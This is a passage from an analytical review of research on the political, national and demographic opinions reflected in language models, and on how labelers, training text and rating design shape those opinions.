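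The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The base models' averaged answers were nearly even across the options on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more, but not towards those of the real population. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model that in effect guesses at random will seem to agree most with whichever group is most divided. If one group splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered answers and another splits 70/20/10/0, random guessing scores 0.83 with the first and 0.63 with the second, although it shares no opinion with either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in the Pew questions that people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most evenly spread answers in their demographic categories. The base models in OpinionQA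 matched these same groups best. The over-65s and the widowed give the least evenly spread answers, so the poor match with older Americans may reflect how much they agree with one another.

This explanation is convincing for the base models and the age gap, but weaker for the shift towards liberals, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest could also be an artifact. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the answer options shuffled. From davinci to text-davinci-003, alignment with liberals then fell from 0.782 to 0.708, and alignment with the very conservative fell from 0.792 to 0.639. Shuffling widened the gap between the two groups in text-davinci-003 from 0.060 to 0.069, whereas it should have shrunk the gap if a bias towards the letter A had been the cause. The correction is incomplete, because they shuffled each question once instead of averaging over every order.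 Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found three exceptions to their pattern before they corrected for order, all large tuned versions of Llama.

Another objection is that chatbot users rarely ask survey questions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with 62 statements and four possible answers, none neutral. When they gave ten models the options without requiring them to choose one, three of the four GPT models and one other never did. In a sample of the answers that the test could not count, 95% stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% argued both sides.

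Most earlier studies avoided refusals by ordering the model to pick an option. This is a serious problem for studying labeling guidelines, because if a company has trained its model to stay neutral, a forced choice removes the behavior the guidelines were meant to produce. In OpinionQA, which has the same weakness, text-davinci-003 refused only about 2% of the time, although its developer encouraged refusals on contentious issues.

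Small changes in wording also changed the models' answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Such rewording reversed its answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and those of a model from the French company Mistral on 14. Röttger and colleagues then asked both models to write texts that took a clear side, such as blog posts and opinion pieces. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral's model did so on 23. Neither went from disagreeing to agreeing, so multiple-choice answers may partly reflect a tendency to agree. On economic questions, about two thirds of the changes were towards the right.

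In the same experiments, however, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten wordings, although their exact positions moved by more than the distance between Biden and Trump. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test mainly on the basis of this consistency, arguing that forced choices lose nuance but different questionnaires put models on the same side. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) adds a practical reason to keep multiple choice, since researchers can compare the resulting distributions directly with those of large human surveys.

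*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), a Swiss study, complicates the claim that models always take the same political side. Models looked left-wing on a questionnaire designed to match voters with candidates, but on 48 real referendums, most models agreed most often with parties of the center and center-right. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48, which suggests that models can still favor one answer regardless of the question. A model's politics may depend on whether the question concerns a principle or a particular law, and most of Pew's questions are closer to principles.

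### What newer American studies find

Researchers still use the OpinionQA data. *Necessary for What?* (2026) uses part of it to test how well models such as GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 can stand in for survey respondents. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses Democrats' and Republicans' answers to simulate feedback from each party.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether the narrowing of opinion persists. It compared three base models with their tuned versions on 59 economic questions from one of the surveys in OpinionQA. The models answered in their own words, as if in an interview, without seeing the options, so the order of the options could not affect their answers. Another model then sorted the answers into Pew's categories.

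| Model | Distance from Americans, base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 |

These are Wasserstein distances averaged over the general public and six groups that the models were told to speak for. An even split across the options would have scored 0.582, so two of the three tuned models did worse than random guessing. The tuned models also roughly doubled the real differences between the groups, while the base models understated them by about 30%. The tuned models' exaggeration looks like the caricature that Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003, although this test didn't use lettered options.

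The tuned models still retained information about public opinion. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked them to estimate the percentages directly, their estimates were generally better than those of the base models. Claude Opus 4.6, which took only this part of the test, did best, with a distance of 0.267. A model can thus predict that Americans are divided and still give the same answer nearly every time. The study doesn't identify which stage of training causes this, so it can't attribute the effect to labelers.

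Age gaps also look small when models state percentages. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports OpinionQA scores out of 100 for five models. The average was 85.1 for people under 30 and 82.7 for those over 65. Claude 3.5 scored 92.5 for the younger group and 92.1 for the older one, while a small Olmo model scored 68.9 and 62.1. Asking for percentages tests a model's knowledge more than its own stance, so these figures aren't comparable with the 2023 ones.

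The best evidence of political lean now comes from tasks that people actually give chatbots. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected real requests for writing help and replaced their subjects with 212 political issues. They ran a large subset of the resulting 2.49 million prompts on eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same kind of stance in at least half of its texts, even when the prompt was neutral. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues. Its usual stance was neutral or mixed on 69 of them and for or against on the other 111. Some of those 111 stances are uncontroversial, such as opposition to domestic violence.

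On 20 issues for which the researchers could compare the texts with US voters' opinions, all eight models were much closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The models were also very similar to one another, as were the chat versions of Qwen, Falcon and Llama, so one company's choice of labelers can't be the whole explanation. Because this comparison used texts, the lean also can't be just an effect of multiple-choice questions.

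Seven of eight models also leaned left in the role-play conversations of *PoliticsBench*, and no model's score moved by more than 8.5 points on the 200-point scale between the first stage and the fourth. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) had models react to politicians' social media posts, and most models favored posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. Some of this preference could be for parties out of power, because the Democrats were in opposition at the time and most models also preferred the Russian opposition to the ruling party. In Ukraine, however, the models supported both the ruling party and the opposition.

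A single left-right score can still hide a lot, as it did with text-davinci-003 and religion. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed commercial models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than models whose weights anyone can download, and they argue for measuring several dimensions. Results also go out of date quickly. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, using the same scripted conversations about abortion. When the user claimed to be strongly liberal, Grok's average position in the third exchange fell from 9.2 to 3.9 on the study's scale. Only 28 of 50 conversations with the older model and 15 of 50 with the newer one produced a position to score, so the size of the change is uncertain.

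All these studies rely on a researcher's or a model's judgment of what counts as left-wing. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment that left that judgment to the public. In it, 10,007 Americans made about 180,000 assessments of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models were biased towards Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. According to Stanford's business school, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one, so perceived slant doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

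The same researchers also tried adding a simple instruction to be neutral. It significantly reduced the slant that people perceived, especially among Republicans, and users reported being more satisfied. The instruction was in the prompt, so the models' training, including the labelers' contribution, did not change. The result is direct evidence that instructions alone can change a stance, though a sentence in a prompt is different from a rule that labelers apply across thousands of comparisons.

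## Nationality: workers in many countries, answers close to American opinion

OpinionQA could show only which Americans a model resembles, but many labelers are not American. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes thousands of young Kenyans logging on to labeling platforms each morning, and similar work in Uganda, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa. Techsoma, which covers African technology, reports that much annotation work takes place in the Global South, where wages are lower. Many of the InstructGPT labelers who answered OpenAI's survey were Filipino or Bangladeshi. But when researchers compare chatbots with international surveys, the chatbots' answers are mostly closest to opinion in the United States and other Western countries. If labelers passed on the opinions of their countries, chatbots should have picked up some Kenyan or Filipino views.

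Labeling covers many kinds of work, so the contrast between the workers' nationalities and the models' opinions is less sharp than it looks. ITWeb lists labeling images, categorizing objects, filtering toxic content and annotating scans, none of which involves choosing between a chatbot's answers. So a country can have a large labeling industry and still supply few of the judgments that could shape a chatbot's opinions.

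### One model and many countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison. It tested a chat model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, which studies people's beliefs in many countries. One question asks whether employers should favor citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

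For each question, the researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the options (P) and the shares of a country's respondents who chose them (Q). They then calculated

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

where M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, similarity is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap at all. A country's score is its average over the questions. Unlike the Wasserstein distance in OpinionQA, this measure ignores the order of the options, so "agree" is as far from "agree strongly" as "disagree strongly" is.

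In one survey question, people chose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Assuming everyone else chose democracy, the model's similarity on this question is 0.55 with the United States, 0.49 with Turkey and 0.22 with Russia. The model is closest to the United States, even though it almost always chooses democracy and about four in ten Americans do not.

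Across all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and several European and South American countries. This model's labelers were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, so it isn't a case of workers elsewhere producing answers close to American opinion. Durmus and colleagues think the likely causes are English training text and English human feedback. They also compared models with different amounts of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. That counts against the labelers as the main cause, at least for this model. The model had also been trained on written principles, some of which encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers were still closest to Western opinion.

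Telling the model which country to speak for changed its answers, but did not always bring them closer to that country's opinion. By default, the model gave a probability of 0.8% to the view that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of both Americans and Russians hold. When the researchers asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability rose to 73.9%. The model gave "morally acceptable" only 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians choose it. Translating the questions had less effect. Even when asked in Russian, the model gave answers closer to opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to opinion in Russia.

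### What changes after the base model

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) compared chat models with their base models in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO are based on Meta's Llama 2, while Starling and Zephyr are based on a Mistral model. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that respondents in all seven countries they chose had answered. For each model, they subtracted its agreement with another country from its agreement with the United States.

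| Lead of the United States over | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The other chat models showed similar trends. All the models agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States before the later training, and more with the United States afterwards. Agreement with Germany, Australia and Brazil did not change significantly relative to agreement with the United States, so the models moved towards a group of countries, not just the United States.

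Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preferences. Tülu, Starling and Zephyr learned from GPT-4's choices between answers, and they moved in the same direction. So a model can shift towards American opinion without humans comparing answers. Human labelers could still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4, and *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) warns that data annotated by GPT models may inherit those models' biases.

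The base models' agreement with Nigeria may be weak evidence of their opinions, because near-random answers tend to match populations whose opinions are divided, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed for American groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem in a comparison of three models. The Polish model Bielik and Google's Gemma seemed to fit China relatively well, which the study attributes to the shape of the response distributions rather than a preference for Chinese values. None of the three models fitted its home country best. Such effects could also explain part of the shift in Ryan's study, since chat models concentrate their answers more than base models do.

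Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used for Starling, which was trained on GPT-4's preferences. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, filled in 181 countries as answers, and ranked the countries by reward. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans, the ranking correlated at 0.93 with how favorably Americans viewed them. But the Starling chatbot did not adopt the reward model's ranking. Its own ranking stayed close to those of other models built on Mistral, which suggests that training text matters more on subjects that rarely come up in preference training.

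Later studies mostly find the same Western lean. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) scored eight models on cultural dimensions and compared them with six countries. Five models were closest to the United States, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek V3.1 was closer to the United States than GPT-5 was, and DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China. However, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran. This is hard to explain by either their labelers or their training text, and it suggests that the ranking of countries depends heavily on the test.

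Averages for "the West" also hide differences within it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared models' answers with those in the European Social Survey and found the best fit in Scandinavia and central Europe and the worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The difference in fit between Sweden and Bulgaria was larger than the difference between groups on any single demographic trait, such as age or education. Sweden isn't known for supplying labelers, so a good fit with a country is poor evidence that its people did the labeling.

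### Labelers can choose only among the answers they see

Suppose a labeler in Nairobi thinks that a chatbot should comfort a bereaved user by appealing to the user's faith. If all the available answers are secular, the labeler will pick the kindest or clearest one, and the preference data won't reflect the labeler's view on religion. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example and shows that the problem is common.

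The researchers, most of whom worked at Meta, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose among four answers in their own language. One was the default answer from a Llama model. The researchers prepared the other three so that two stood at opposite ends of a scale of values and one was balanced.

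The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In all five countries, average preferences clustered around the balanced answers, but a substantial share of people held each of the four combinations of values.

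The researchers then put the same requests to 21 models, and GPT-4o rated the answers on the two scales. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular and self-expression side. To compare the models' range with people's, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and counted the people who scored at least as high on both. Only 41% did, even though this count includes people more secular or individualistic than any model.

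The models' answers are so similar that they limit what labelers can teach. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival answer 30% of the time, averaged over the models. A labeler who always preferred the traditional answer could therefore choose it in only about one set out of seven. Hiring more labelers in religious countries would do little to change this.

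Using answers from many different models did not solve the problem. Four training and prompting methods all struggled to steer a chatbot towards any of the four kinds of values when the researchers used PRISM, an existing dataset with answers from 21 models. Models rarely gave traditional or survival answers by default, but they could when prompted. When the researchers asked a single model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", traditional answers appeared in 60% of the sets and survival answers in 53%, and all four methods worked better with these answers.

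The language of the conversation also mattered more in Zhang's study than in Durmus's. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi. The results don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and languages, and Zhang's looked at written answers to ordinary requests instead of survey responses.

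### Training on one country at a time

Zhang and colleagues used their sampling method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, used it to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of people in each country. Their models matched the values, personality and morals of the target populations better than the best alternative they tried, with an average relative improvement of 8.6%.

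However, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the labelers' country. Dey and colleagues also gave each model a description of the person who made the choice, including age, education and politics. They added explanations, written by another language model, of why someone with that background might prefer the answer. Either addition could have taught the models something about a country that the choices alone would not.

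*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used survey respondents instead of labelers. It took 100 people from each of 20 countries, matched to the national population by sex, age and education. Language models turned each person's survey answers into realistic dilemmas, each with one response that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. The study then trained Llama 3.1 8B by DPO separately on the data from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

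The evaluation compared the models' scores on 900 dilemmas with a separate study of workplace culture, based on more than 17,000 middle managers. Training on a country's data brought the model closer to that country's profile, with errors up to 27.7% smaller than those of strong alternatives, such as telling the model the user's country or training on Community Alignment. In blind comparisons, evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the trained models' responses more typical of their countries' values.

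The preferences in PLURAL are synthetic, so the study can't show how paid labelers in Zimbabwe would judge answers. It does show that standard preference training can move a model towards a country's values when the data contains them. If labelers in Kenya or the Philippines don't move a model towards their countries' values, the most likely reason is that the data contains none of those values, or too little of them to affect the model.

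### The word "delve"

Some people think labelers have influenced chatbots' vocabulary. ChatGPT often used the word "delve", and in 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern connected this with outsourced labeling in Africa. According to the hypothesis, "delve" is more common in the English of some labelers, such as Nigerians, who therefore rewarded answers that used it.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) tested the idea. They identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had spread rapidly in medical abstracts. "Delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. They then searched the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from different varieties of the language, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety.

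That is only weak evidence against Hern. The corpus has about a million words for most varieties, and in 2020 all forms of "delve" together appeared about once per million words in medical abstracts. At that rate, a variety's sample would contain about one example, too few to show even a large difference between Nigerian and British English.

Juzek and Ward also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but preferred the version without the words when the other had "delve" in its opening sentence. The researchers suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

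Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025), found the expected preference for words that models overuse, but the effect was small. The researchers identified these words by comparing Llama 3.2 before and after its later training to see which had become more common. "Nuanced", for instance, went from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million. They then recruited 400 people, 90% of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between two versions of an abstract, one with many of these words and one with few. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained. People chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

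By the two-answer formula, even a preference this slight could lead a model that was equally likely to use either wording to choose the favored one 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and nearly always at β = 0.01. But the experiment does not confirm Hern's hypothesis, because the researchers had removed texts containing "delve" and other notorious AI words, and they did not run the same test on British or American raters, who might have had the same preference. Juzek and Ward list age, location, dialect and the rating task as possible causes. Hurried raters anywhere might take elaborate words as a sign of quality.

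Even if Hern is right about "delve", it doesn't follow that African labelers influenced chatbots' opinions. Almost every comparison between answers can record a preference for certain words, whereas few of InstructGPT's prompts asked for opinions. Zhang's results also suggest that alternative answers differ in wording far more often than in values. And a labeler checking an answer on abortion against the company's guidelines knows they are making a judgment on a sensitive subject, but few guidelines would warn against slightly favoring the word "nuanced". For the same reasons, the American lean in chatbots' opinions is not evidence against an African influence on their vocabulary.

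### Explaining the American lean

English training text is the best-supported explanation. It could account for the similar lean in models from different companies, including DeepSeek, and for the Starling chatbot's tendency to rank countries as its base model does. It does not easily explain why Ryan's models moved further towards American opinion after the base stage. The examples used in later training may have added to the lean, since they were also mostly in English (99.9% for Zephyr and 87% for Tülu), but Tülu's larger share of other languages did not prevent the shift. English text is also not necessarily American, so the content and sources of the examples may matter more than their language.

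Guidelines written in the United States could explain why labelers' nationality has so little visible effect on models' opinions. Detailed guidelines can override labelers' personal views, as in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, and OpenAI also screened its labelers for agreement with its researchers. But none of the international comparisons tested this explanation by changing the guidelines while keeping the labelers the same. The Chinese model DeepSeek also gives answers close to American opinion, which suggests that American guidelines aren't necessary to produce such answers, although its training data could contain answers from models trained under those guidelines.

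When the guidelines don't cover a question, labelers may also guess what the client wants. A labeler whose next job depends on matching the reviewer's choices has good reason to pick the answer an American company would like, even on a question about religion or family. This is plausible but hard to distinguish from following the guidelines. A researcher could separate the two by removing the guidelines and having the same labelers judge the same answers twice, once for themselves and once for an American client.

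Finally, labelers' opinions may not be typical of their country. Online labelers are comfortable in English and, as in OpenAI's survey, mostly young and educated. People within each of Zhang's five countries differed widely, so a recruiter could easily hire Indian labelers who are much more secular than India as a whole. Agarwal and colleagues point out that even in PRISM, which covers 75 countries, participants are mostly white and highly educated, and more than 40% come from the United States and Britain. They also found too few evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe on the recruitment platform Prolific to run their test in those countries.

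If this last explanation is right, labelers' nationality is a poor guide to their opinions, but labelers could still influence the model's opinions. To test it, researchers would need labelers from different countries to judge the same answers under the same instructions, as American and German raters did in one experiment. They would also need to record how each labeler's views compare with those of the wider population.

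## An experiment that trained models on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, asked Americans and Germans to rate chatbot answers, then trained separate models on different groups' ratings. The answers came from one collection, and the starting models and training method stayed the same, so a difference between two of the finished models is evidence that the choice of raters affects the model.

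German and American participants did not differ significantly on anything they rated. The significant differences were between men and women, liberals and conservatives, Black and White participants, and, in one case, age groups. This fits the suspicion that a labeler's country is a poor predictor of their judgments, though comparing two wealthy Western countries is a weak test of it.

### What the participants rated

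The researchers used keywords to pick out prompts about gender from existing test collections. One was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". They generated the answers with Wizard-Vicuna 7B Uncensored, a model without safety filters, because they wanted participants to see offensive answers too. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to respond as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. They kept 1,761 prompt-answer pairs.

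Between September 2024 and January 2025, the researchers recruited 1,095 people through Prolific. Each participant rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and saw a one-sentence definition of each dimension. Toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or attacks on particular groups. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account.

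People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85.3% of cases. Participants also found 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers toxic. An answer can be both if it uses violent language to validate a user's anger, as one did about a man who had killed a child.

### How the groups rated

Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. The figure refers to odds. If a woman had an even chance of calling an answer toxic, a comparable man would do so about 45% of the time. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% above those of liberals, and Black participants' odds were 44% above those of White participants. Starting from an even chance, that means 56% for conservatives and 59% for Black participants. (The paper's abstract gives 27.9% for conservatives, which is the figure for sensitivity.)

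These estimates come from a statistical model that adjusts for the other traits the researchers recorded. Liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings did not differ significantly, although many of the answers were about the role of women.

### How the models differed

Ali and colleagues then trained seven open, "uncensored" models of different sizes. For each contrast, they used DPO to make two versions of every model, with the same number of ratings from each group. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 and to judge whether each answer showed emotional awareness. They pooled the results over the seven models.

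| Ratings used for training | Scored on | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini found about five more answers in every hundred emotionally aware.

The researchers also scored each model on the dimension it had not been trained on and found no significant differences between groups (p-values of 0.50 to 0.88). They conclude that the groups' preferences had no unintended effect on the other dimension. But in another of their experiments, which used everybody's ratings, training on one dimension did affect the other. Training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness itself (0.083). Training on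 emotional awareness alone cut toxicity by about 0.146.

### Why generous raters produced lower-scoring models

Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than liberals and White participants did, yet the models trained on their ratings showed less of it.

A group's average rating doesn't predict how a model trained on its ratings will behave, because DPO trains the model on which of two answers was rated higher, not on how high either rating was. Suppose an upset user gets three answers, one warm, one polite and one curt, and liberals rate them 4, 3 and 2 for emotional awareness. If conservatives rate each answer one point higher, they give 5, 4 and 3. Both groups put the answers in the same order, so their ratings produce the same training pairs and the same model.

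Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so most training pairs probably compared one person's rating with another's. These comparisons add noise, but if two groups' ratings differ by the same amount on every answer, that difference still cancels out.

When a group is more generous to some answers than to others, its generosity affects what a model learns. If conservatives gave the polite answer the same 4 as the warm one, for ratings of 4, 4 and 2, their average would be higher than the liberals'. But their ratings would no longer show a preference for warmth over politeness, so training on them would do less to make a model warm.

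The result for toxicity seems more natural, since women objected to more of the answers and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. As in the other two contrasts, the stricter group's ratings produced the model that GPT-4o-mini scored better. Women's strictness would also have cancelled out if it had been uniform. So unless the difference between the models arose by chance, women must have ordered some answers differently from men or drawn distinctions that men didn't.

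Ali and colleagues write that the models differ because the groups "differ fundamentally in how they evaluate harm and emotional quality", but they do not explain why the direction of the difference is reversed.

The judge may partly explain the difference in scores. If conservatives see emotional awareness in practical advice and liberals see it in sympathetic words, a judge that bases its scores on sympathetic words will rate the liberals' model higher. Conservatives may well have preferred their own model, but the researchers did not ask them. Random disagreement among raters is a less convincing explanation. Conservatives agreed with one another less than liberals did, but Black participants agreed with one another more than White participants did, at least on toxicity.

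Until somebody settles this, the scores can't be used to rank labelers by quality. A developer who used them that way would hire fewer Black and conservative labelers to get a more emotionally aware chatbot. Ali and colleagues instead recommend a more diverse pool.

### Who rates, and what happens to the ratings

The same study also varied the rating scale and how it handled disagreement, using toxicity ratings from all participants. Training on five-point ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, three-point ratings by 0.225 and binary ones by 0.198. The five-point models were trained on every individual rating. Averaging the ratings of each answer instead cut toxicity by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, picking one rater at random by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039.

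These figures are differences between trained and untrained models, while the 0.035 for women and men is a difference between two trained models, so they can't be compared directly. Subtracting one design's effect from another's makes them comparable.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings or their average | 0.013 |
| Five-point or three-point scale | 0.017 |
| Women's or men's ratings | 0.035 |
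| Five-point or binary scale | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 |
| All ratings or one rater at random | 0.096 |
| All ratings or unanimous ones only | 0.203 |

Changing the raters' gender thus had about the same effect as changing the rating scale from five points to two. Combining ratings by majority vote had more than twice that effect. Ali and colleagues claim that technical choices matter more than demographics, which is true of how a developer combines ratings but hardly of the scale.

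Requiring unanimity did so badly partly because it leaves little training data. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so only about 260 of the 1,761 answers would remain. The binary scale also lost data because the researchers dropped neutral ratings.

Majority vote and averaging both leave one rating per answer, so the number of ratings doesn't explain why majority vote did worse. But only averaging takes account of a dissenter's rating. If two people strongly disagree that an answer is toxic and a third strongly agrees, a majority vote records the answer as not toxic at all, while the average is one step higher on the scale. Companies may therefore lose more of a minority's judgment by taking majority votes than they gain by recruiting diverse raters. The study compared the two methods only on toxicity, and the results could differ for political questions, on which two large camps oppose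 each other.

Training method is the only design choice with a comparable result for emotional awareness. DPO raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another, raised it by 0.029. The gap of 0.055 is close to the 0.049 gap between liberals and conservatives.

### How firm the result is

Unlike surveys of finished chatbots, the experiment supports the causal claim that changing the pool of raters changes the model. It is less clear which of the raters' traits causes the change. The researchers split participants by one trait at a time, so the conservatives may also have differed from the liberals in age, sex or religion. Their statistical model adjusted the ratings for some of these traits, but the language models were trained on the unadjusted ratings.

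The p-values understate the problem of chance. Only 138 participants were Black, so they supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, covering at most 39% of the answers. An equal number of White participants' ratings would have covered a partly different set of answers. Agreement among the seven models can't rule out that one set happened to contain more instructive answers, because all seven learned from the same two sets and would all show the benefit.

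This kind of training often produces small accidental differences between models. On a general-knowledge exam unrelated to the ratings, Qwen3 14B scored 60.3% after training on liberals' ratings and 57.5% after training on conservatives'. Llama 3 8B scored higher after training on conservatives' ratings, with 55.8% compared to 54.2%. A useful control would be to divide the participants into two groups at random, train a model on each group's ratings, and measure how much the models differ.

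Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time. That sample is too small to reveal a five-point shift caused by a consistent bias toward one group's idea of emotional awareness. Such a bias would not average out over many answers, as random errors mostly would.

Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Their chance-corrected agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 for conservatives to 0.44 for Black participants, well below the 0.78 for labelers with detailed guidelines in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment. Ali and colleagues gave only short definitions and did not vary the instructions, so the differences between groups might be smaller under detailed guidelines.

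*BA-DPO* (2026) makes the general claim more credible. It tested whether DPO picks up biases that annotators share, using one dataset with planted biases of known size and another with real annotators' biases about the length and formatting of answers. The trained models picked up the bias in every case. According to the paper, one reason for studying only length and formatting was the lack of any known public dataset with identified annotators in which answers carry markers of gender or race.

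### Training on one party's opinions

Ali and colleagues did not ask their models any political questions. Two experiments from 2026 measured models' political stances after training on one party's opinions, but those opinions came from the Pew surveys in OpinionQA, not from labelers.

In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues turned survey questions into messages a user might type, and had a language model write a reply arguing for each possible answer. They made one set of training pairs for Democrats and one for Republicans, in which the preferred reply argued for that party's most common answer. Each set had 28,170 pairs on the same 939 questions. The researchers trained four models by DPO and tested them on 265 other questions.

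The models trained on each party's ratings came to match that party's most common answers more often. The Democrats' models started ahead and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap, and this order held in all four models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier training had pushed the models to the left, which made them harder to move to the right, but they did not test this. If this explanation is correct, equal numbers of Democratic and Republican labelers would not necessarily produce a model equally close to both parties.

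The researchers repeated the training for groups defined by gender, education, income and marital status. Across all five traits, on questions where groups differed, models gave the most common answer of the group they were trained on 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1% before training. They gave another group's answer 28.0% of the time, slightly less than before. The training therefore taught them the views of a particular group and not just popular answers.

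The opinions used in training also affected the models' tone. The researchers showed the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where other users had said yes. Republican-trained models affirmed the posters less than before in all four cases, and Democrat-trained models affirmed them more in three. This resembles the higher emotional awareness that Ali and colleagues found after training on liberals' ratings, although comforting someone who is in the wrong is not quite the same as emotional awareness. Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, and they too propose random groups as a control for future work.

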